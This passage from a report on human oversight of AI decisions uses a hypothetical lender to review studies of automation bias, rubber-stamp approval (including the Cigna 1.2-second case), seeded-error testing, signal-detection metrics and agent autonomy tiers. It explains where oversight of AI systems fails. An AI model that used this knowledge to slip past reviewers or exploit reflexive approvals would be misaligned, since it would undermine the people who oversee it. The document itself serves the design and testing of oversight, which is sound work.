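Escalating everything did worse than escalating less at all three capacities. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer and relies on one person's judgment of which actions were dangerous. When three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to decide how many cases a real reviewer should see.

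The result also depends on the order of the cases. In this model, a review can make the reviewer worse only at later cases. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, continuing down the list would do no harm and would still catch some of the remaining errors. The lender's applications can wait a few hours, so it can put the riskiest at the start of each shift. An agent's requests arrive one at a time, and the agent may be unable to continue until somebody answers, so the lender has to send its reviewers fewer of these requests or hire more reviewers.

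## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The lender's plans assume that a careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors she sees. If she caught only 20 per cent, reviewing the 144 riskiest applications would correct six errors a day instead of 21. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people often cannot perform the oversight that policies require, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable.

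### Green's argument and the replies

Green examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms in government, including laws, official guidance and documents about risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

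Green finds little evidence that people oversee algorithms reliably. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" each time. Employees with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. Part of the problem is that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green considers this harder than making the prediction unaided.

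His second objection is about responsibility. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If one of the lender's reviewers had opened the carpenter's file and missed the wrong income, managers could have blamed her in the same way, even though the fault began with their own income rule.

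Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. The algorithm should have a smaller role the less trustworthy it is and the more the decision depends on individual circumstances. Green would ban some uses. If the plan relies on people to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can, first with lay volunteers and then with the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

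Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. His criticism therefore applies to the lender's four reviewers but not to the head of credit risk when she decides whether to release a model. His proposal is a kind of release gate. A private lender has no voters to consult, but it could test its reviewers before relying on them.

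In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the evidence on whether people catch a machine's errors is mixed, and cite studies in which operators did. For oversight to reduce risk, they argue, the overseer must meet four conditions: she must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer whose job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders is not in control of her actions, even if she means well. A manager can use these conditions to find out why a reviewer is missing errors, though they don't predict how many she will catch.

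Other critics also do not reject oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, calls it a necessary safeguard that rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must prove whether oversight works. Green would presume that it fails until an agency shows otherwise, and experiments with professionals give some support to that presumption.

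### Hiring and lending decisions

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which someone lent them money and they chose how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

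Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the fair model as often as the generic one. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The models still changed which applicants were successful. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

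Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. But a biased model influenced them even though they constantly disagreed with it. This is a problem for regulators because some official guidance that Green reviewed treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that oversight is not meaningful. The professionals in this experiment would easily have passed that test, even though their decisions reproduced the model's discrimination.

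The experiment differs from real lending in important ways. The professionals had to choose one of two people, could not ask for more documents, and earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair. A bank that rewarded its staff in the same way might get similar results.

### Court filings

Reviewers do better when they can check a recommendation against documents. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4 per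 cent of these cases and reduced the amount in 10 per cent, and in 32 per cent the creditor should have corrected the filing first.

The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to recommend whether each requirement is satisfied, and links each recommendation to passages in the case file. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, and took 26 per cent less time.

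The table compares 204 reviews by each group. The numbers of defects caught follow from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues report.

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of cases with such a defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| A smaller amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| A corrected filing | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The assistant helped most with amounts. Students who used it still missed two of the 11 most serious defects. They also missed seven of 19 problems with the debtor's address, one more than the students without it, and each group missed three of the six gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helped or hurt with any one requirement. Much of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant wrongly found a defect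 serious enough for refusal in 18 per cent of sound cases, compared with 9 per cent for those with it.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that students working alone would probably have avoided. Students using the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that AI helps human reviewers than that reviewers make AI more accurate.

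The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the assistant's benefit. The software marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied, which would have caused the slower group to miss more defects. But court attorneys have much less time than the students did, so the assistant might help them more.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

American judges have used risk scores for years. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence, including the first randomised trial of such a score in real courts. The trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend about as often as judges who did not see it.

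The judges ignored the score's recommendations 30 per cent of the time, and they may often have been right to do so. The researchers who analysed the trial found that the recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and were wrong more often than judges' unaided decisions. The trial does not show how judges would have responded to a better score.

Some judges also make better decisions than others. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some outperformed the algorithm by using information it lacked. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence against an adult or other aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The lender's average catch rate could hide similar differences between its four reviewers, so the lender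 should check each reviewer's overrides as well as the total.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score fell over time. This is good evidence against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines, though judges have more status and independence than most employees.

The best-known success comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20 based on official records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the live system, making some scores wrong.

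De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the staff had seen and the decisions they had made. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They did not depend on the score alone, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

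Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the study measured error against the score the model should have produced, not against what later happened to the child. Still, the employees were handling real cases, and nobody had told them to look for a fault. Green acknowledges the result. This is also the closest parallel to the carpenter's case, because in both the software misread information that a person could find elsewhere.

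### Combinations of people and AI

Individual studies like these can mislead. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while the combinations did better at creating content. Combinations also tended to succeed where people alone were better than the AI alone.

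Reviewers can catch most of a model's errors and still increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the lender's reviewers check 144 randomly chosen applications, and the model's recommendation is wrong for about seven. The reviewers catch five of these but also overturn 5 per cent of the 137 correct recommendations, or about seven. They have missed two errors and introduced about seven, so about nine decisions are wrong. If the lender had followed the model alone, about seven would have been wrong.

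Later work suggests that this average may not reflect a fixed trait of people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the 2022–23 experiments in the same collection show no overall effect in either direction. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 original studies and argues that most lacked features that would have helped participants learn. People who never find out whether the AI was right have little chance of learning when to trust it.

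Requiring people with AI advice to beat both the person alone and the AI alone is also a strict test. In an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting defendants' behaviour, people with algorithmic advice did better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. An organisation that must have a person make the decision, such as a court, would count that as an improvement, but one that could let the algorithm decide would not.

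### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, she might approve a loan without looking at a forged payslip because the fraud filter had not flagged it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, she might decline a carpenter's loan application on the system's recommendation, even though the carpenter's tax return, open in front of her, supports the application.

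Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the causes of automation bias include the reviewer's motivation and her organisation as well as the software's design. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of the bias, but the deployer sets their workload and targets. It is also hard to prove that the bias caused a particular mistake, especially when nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

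People can also give a system too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment with radiologists, most of whom were less accurate than the AI advising them. On average, the AI's advice did not improve their accuracy. It helped when the AI was confident, but when the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did worse with the advice than without it.

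Prejudice may affect which recommendations people accept. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study overrode the fair model to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it matched their preferences. Their figures only partly support this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly without AI as with either model. The fair model didn't make their prejudice worse or stop them from acting on it. Green cites stronger evidence from American courts, where judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

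Even conscientious reviewers are limited by a lack of time. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases spent 14 minutes on each, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

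More time does not help a reviewer who has only the information the model had, such as the carpenter's wrong income. The hotline staff and the better judges had other sources. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-examined an earlier experiment that had reported encouraging results for people supervising language models. The participants probably succeeded partly because they knew answers that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

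Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for when they must take over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. This is plausible, but much of the evidence they cite concerns critical thinking in general or tasks such as writing essays. It does not show how quickly an experienced loan officer would become worse at spotting a bad recommendation.

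Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and let it stand. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals said that they represented their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. Sterz and colleagues warn about options that do not work in practice, such as a stop button that has no effect. The lender could create a milder version of this problem by requiring a written justification only when reviewers disagree with the model, because a tired reviewer could then finish sooner by agreeing.

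### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer can record her own decision before the software shows her the model's. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with the help of algorithms. It probably works because people who see an answer first tend to stay close to it.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's recommendation has a drawback when the model is usually right. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases. A loan officer who has recorded a wrong answer may defend it against a correct recommendation. The lender could reduce this risk by asking her to record only facts beforehand. For example, she would enter the income from the tax return before seeing the recorded income and the recommendation.

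### Explanations and warnings

Studies that Green cites found that explaining a model's predictions did not help people use them better, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations. In one study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see how much an applicant's gender had raised or lowered the generic model's grade, but they followed that model as often as the fair one.

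Pointing people to evidence may work better than telling them how the model reasoned. Nielsen and colleagues ran an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant parts of a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The default-judgment assistant also cited passages, but no students received its recommendations without the citations, so the effect of the citations cannot be isolated.

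Another approach is to present the case for both answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions, of which the language model GPT-4 answered 75 per cent correctly. Some participants read the model's arguments for each of two answers before discussing the question with it. Those participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. The lender's model is right 95 per cent of the time, so even a slight increase in wrongly rejected recommendations could cancel out the benefit.

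A warning that the system makes mistakes seems to do little by itself. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but after researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones. The Joint Research Centre warned professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it no less often than the fair model. Everyone who used the generic model received the warning, so the study doesn't show whether they would have followed it more often without one.

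### Training, feedback and rotation

According to the research Green reviews, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not remove it, even when trainers explicitly tell people to verify the system's output. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training as inconsistent. The default-judgment experiment cannot show whether its 80 minutes of training helped, because both groups received it.

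Giving reviewers feedback is more promising. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare experiments in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who learned immediately whether each prediction was right did considerably better than participants in studies without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, and real judges rarely get such quick answers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender can tell a reviewer the next day whether she missed a wrong income figure. Planting errors for reviewers to find would give it a regular supply of cases with known answers.

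Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills. They base these recommendations on general research about attention and automation and do not test them. To help preserve skills, the lender could have each reviewer assess a few applications a day from scratch, without seeing the model's recommendation. If each did four, the team would have time for 128 reviews of the model's output instead of 144. Since the benefit is uncertain, the lender should try this with two of the four reviewers first and compare their catch rates with those of the other two.

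### A second reviewer

The EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A second reader can find things that the first one missed. When pairs of research assistants independently audited the Los Angeles cases, they disagreed in up to 12 per cent of cases about whether a given requirement was met, so one of the two was wrong in each of those cases.

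If each of two reviewers catches 70 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91 per cent. But reviewers who see the same misleading recommendation are likely to miss the same errors, and a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the file may read it less carefully. Double review also takes twice as much time, so the lender could cover only 72 of its 144 riskiest files each day. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors in those 144 files are in the top 72. Two independent reviewers per file would then catch about 18 errors a day, compared with 21 for single review of all 144. The lender should therefore reserve double review for its largest loans, where a missed error costs far more.

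### AI assistance for reviewers

The default-judgment experiment showed the clearest measured improvement in accuracy and speed, but its participants were law students checking facts in documents. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular date, amount or address. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 guide people's online research into its own answers, the guidance gave no overall advantage. One difference is that the students could compare each recommendation with the original filing, while Recchia's participants took advice from the same model they were trying to check.

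Another kind of assistance, conformal prediction, narrows the choice to a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks from them. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had to choose from the set. This could help recruiters sort job applications into many categories, but it would add little to a loan decision, because a set with more than one answer would contain both "approve" and "decline".

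The lender would gain more from an assistant that finds the annual income in a tax return and shows the page next to the figure the model used. The reviewer could then check the carpenter's income in a few seconds and spend the rest of her ten minutes on questions she cannot answer from the documents.

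## Testing whether a review point works

The lender cannot tell from a reviewer's approval rate whether she is paying attention. Suppose she approves 970 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 97 per cent, and is right to overturn the other 30. If the model made 43 errors, she caught 70 per cent of them. If it made 150, she caught only 20 per cent and approved the other 120.

A better test measures results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges it by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. In that paper, oversight can mean taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the human and the system together outperform either alone. The lender employs its four reviewers to detect errors,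 so it needs to know how many they find.

### Sensitivity and bias

A catch rate alone is not enough to show whether a review point works, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as noticing a faint sound. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

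Let H be the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that she overturns. The two measures are

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0. Sensitivity, d', is 0 for a reviewer who does no better than chance. Bias, c, is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to object and negative for one who objects readily.

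If a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and overturns 10 per cent of correct recommendations, Z(H) is 0.52 and Z(F) is −1.28. Her d' is therefore about 1.8 and her c about 0.38. The table compares her with two other invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Reluctant | 50 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 1.81 | 0.91 |
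| Suspicious | 70 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.05 | 0 |

The reluctant reviewer can tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as the careful reviewer can, but she wants stronger evidence before she objects. The lender might help her by removing the extra paperwork for overturning a recommendation. The suspicious reviewer needs better information or more time. If her manager only told her to object less, she would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, so small differences in d' mean little.

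Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs, but an organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. If the lender considers it unfair to treat two similar applicants differently, it can test whether reviewers notice such a pair. But if the lender defines unfairness as one group suffering more errors than another, no reviewer can see that in a single file.

An experiment shows why the lender should track bias as well as accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports on 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Others had no help, or had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme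 was present than people without help did (their response criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34). People with only the tools kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and a "hit" was a theme they found, not an AI error they caught. The lender can't infer from the result which kind of mistake its own reviewers tend to make. But the result does mean that a new review screen could change their mistakes without changing their accuracy.

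### Seeding known errors

The lender can calculate a catch rate only if it knows which recommendations are wrong. It usually doesn't know this for real applications, but it does for seeded errors because it planted them.

The lender first collects errors from complaints, corrections and past incidents. It then copies old applications, changes the names and inserts one error into each, avoiding errors that are too obvious to be a useful test, such as an income with three extra zeros. Two experienced colleagues check that the recommendation is wrong and that a careful reader could tell this from the file.

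Next, the lender makes sure the seeds cannot do harm. A label that reviewers cannot see stops the system from sending a letter, paying out a loan or contacting a credit agency. The label also keeps the seeds out of the error figures, the drift index and any data the lender uses to train a model.

The software then mixes the seeds into the queue at random times, in the same format as real files. A seed counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies its error, since she might reject the file because of an unrelated doubt. Within a day, somebody shows her the seeds she missed and asks what she looked at. If she can show that a seed was ambiguous, the lender removes it from the results.

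If seeds make up 5 per cent of the 144 daily reviews, the team reviews about seven a day and reaches 100 in 14 days. Reviewing the seeds takes about 70 minutes of the team's time each day. If the reviewers catch 70 of the 100, the 95 per cent interval for their true catch rate runs from about 60 to 78 per cent. To calculate d', the lender also needs the false-alarm rate, which it can estimate by having a colleague recheck the real recommendations that reviewers overturned.

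The total can hide a particular weakness, as in these invented results:

| Seeded error | Seeds | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's recorded income does not match the payslip | 40 | 36 |
| An existing debt is missing | 25 | 19 |
| The payslip is forged | 20 | 11 |
| A self-employed applicant's income comes from one poor month | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The last type is the error that lost the carpenter her loan. With only 15 seeds, its true catch rate could be from 11 to 52 per cent, but even 52 per cent is far below the 90 per cent rate for employees' incomes.

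Airports have long used this method. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag, then displays a message to the screener that the threat was false. Organisations can therefore run this kind of test continuously during real work. Loan files are harder to fake than X-ray images, because a forged payslip must match the bank statements and the rest of the file, except for any discrepancy the lender intends.

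### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, as psychologists have found in laboratory versions of baggage screening. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. If rarity made the lender's careful reviewer behave like the reluctant one, her catch rate would fall from 70 to 50 per cent, although her sensitivity had not changed.

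Seeding can therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because it makes errors more common. In a random sample of the lender's applications, 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and adding seeded errors would raise this to nearly 10 per cent. With a better model that was wrong only once in 200 cases, the same number of seeded errors would make errors about 11 times as common.

The problem is serious if the lender tests for two weeks and then stops, since its reviewers may become less alert once the seeds are gone. If it keeps seeding at the same rate, they always work under test conditions. A lender that cannot spare the time could drop to one seed per reviewer per week, but it would need 25 weeks to collect 100 results. Over a long period, it could compare results at the two seeding rates to see whether the rarity of seeds affects how well its own staff catch them.

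### What approval logs can show

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which use a lot of resources. Approval logs are an option between these two, and they take little effort to collect because the software already records every decision.

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect. If opening and reading a tax return takes at least a minute, a reviewer who decides in 20 seconds has not read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have left the file open during lunch. The lender should look at the whole distribution, because an average of ten minutes could come from a few very long reviews and many very short ones. The lender can also log which documents she opened.

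The number of rejections and edits is informative if the lender knows roughly how many errors to expect. A reviewer who takes random files sees 720 in 20 working days, and about 36 of the recommendations are wrong. If she changes none, she is not catching errors, but even if she changes 36, she may have changed the wrong ones. Reviewers who know that managers count rejections can also reject a few files at random, which would not help them find a seeded error.

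### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Extremely short reviews can be strong evidence on their own that a review point isn't working. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims whose treatment did not match the diagnosis, and former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

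Cigna replied that the process, called PxDx, simply matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically, and that the check happens after treatment, so no patient is denied care. A patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a new diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not mention the 1.2-second figure in its published reply.

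The reported time of 1.2 seconds casts doubt on the claim that doctors reviewed these cases, whether or not PxDx counts as AI. That may be long enough if a case can be decided by matching two codes, but then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to the software's answer. If the decision needs medical judgment, 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to exercise it.

Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some plaintiffs proceed with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that any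 of its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims had broken federal benefits law.

By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and the judge had not yet considered whether they could represent other policyholders. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027, so the California court has not decided whether the reviews were adequate. The stipulation also mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

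### Reversals and blind re-review

If people often win their appeals, the original reviews were probably poor, but reviews may also be poor when few are overturned. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. ProPublica describes a patient who appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An organisation that counted only its internal appeals would have recorded the first review as correct.

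Blind re-review avoids some of these problems. A second reviewer examines a random sample of finished files without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and someone then compares the two decisions. The sample includes people who never appeal, and the comparison can expose kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. The second reviewer can be wrong too, so a third person has to settle disagreements.

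Blind re-review is slow because most files contain no error. To find 100 real errors in random files, the second reviewer would have to examine about 2,000 files, which would take 333 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing 100 seeded files takes less than 17 hours. The lender should use seeds to measure the catch rate, and re-review a few real files every day to check whether the seeds resemble the errors its system makes.

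### The Agent Reliability Profile

It can also be unclear whether the people who approve an AI agent's actions are really checking them. In September 2026, Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues circulated a draft for comment, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which proposes a way for banks and other financial firms to address this. An Agent Reliability Profile states how independently and in what setting an agent works, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Each statement must be specific enough for a test to disprove it.

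The profile has five tiers of autonomy and a label for agents that nobody has properly described. The examples from the lender are invented.

| Tier | What the agent does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Summarises a tax return |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | Drafts a letter that a reviewer edits and sends |
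| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every important action | Prepares an application and pauses before each change to the file |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | Assesses small loans and refers unclear incomes |
| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | Freezes an account under fixed fraud rules |
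| U | Unknown, because nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it fails | An agent that staff set up without telling anyone |

An agent qualifies for T2 only if the logs show that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. Software that requires approval is not enough. The evidence also includes whether the screen shows the exact record that will change and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. A further test, which Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing, uses seeded errors. The firm inserts wrong but harmless proposals and blocks them before they take effect.

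If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, regardless of the policy. Even T3 may be too generous, because its description depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, and an agent built to wait for approval at every step may be unable to do that.

The profile does not yet set minimums for review time, number of edits or catch rate, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need validation in the field. They also say it is an open question whether tests of reviewers' complacency predict how the same people respond to unusual cases in real operations. At the lender, a reviewer who finds seeded income errors might still miss a new kind of fraud.

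A profile is valid for a limited period, one month in the paper's examples, and can expire sooner if the model or its controls change significantly. The lender should likewise repeat its own test when it changes the model, the review screen or the number of files per reviewer.

### Fairness to the reviewers

Seeding involves deceiving employees about individual files, so the lender should tell them beforehand that it seeds files, why it does so, and who will see the results. It doesn't have to tell them which files are seeds. Hsu and colleagues say that such measurements need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

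Individual scores are also too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone. In 14 days each of the four reviewers sees about 25 seeds. If one catches 15 and another 20, their rates are 60 and 80 per cent, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. One reviewer may have received harder seeds. The lender should use early results to improve the whole team's work, and combine results from several months of comparable seeds before it judges any one reviewer.

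The test conditions must match what the lender expects of its staff. If managers allow ten minutes for a file but criticise anyone who takes more than five, a low catch rate reflects their target at least as much as the reviewer's ability. Time she spends on seeds should count as normal work. She should also be able to see her results, challenge them and report when her workload makes careful review impossible.

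### When a review point fails

As with a release gate, the lender should define failure before it sees the results. Suppose it sets a minimum catch rate of 60 per cent. The review point passes if the whole 95 per cent interval is above this figure and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the lender adds more seeds. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeds, the review point just passes. If they catch 50, it fails, because the interval runs from 40 to just under 60 per cent.

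After a failure, the lender has less protection than it planned. It expected its reviewers to catch 21 of the 30 errors a day among the riskiest files. At a catch rate of 50 per cent they catch 15, so six more errors than planned get through each day, or 180 in 30 days. The lender should recheck recent approvals, starting with the largest loans, and delay doubtful payments until it has a better check. It should also stop using the reviewers' approvals as training data, because this could reinforce poor oversight, a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

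The next step is to find the cause. If d' has fallen, the reviewers may lack time, skill or documents. If d' is unchanged but c has risen, they may be afraid to object or may expect too few errors. If they caught errors and the loans went ahead anyway, either the software didn't act on their decisions or they lacked the authority to stop the loans. The lender should fix the cause and test again with new seeds, because the reviewers will remember the old ones.

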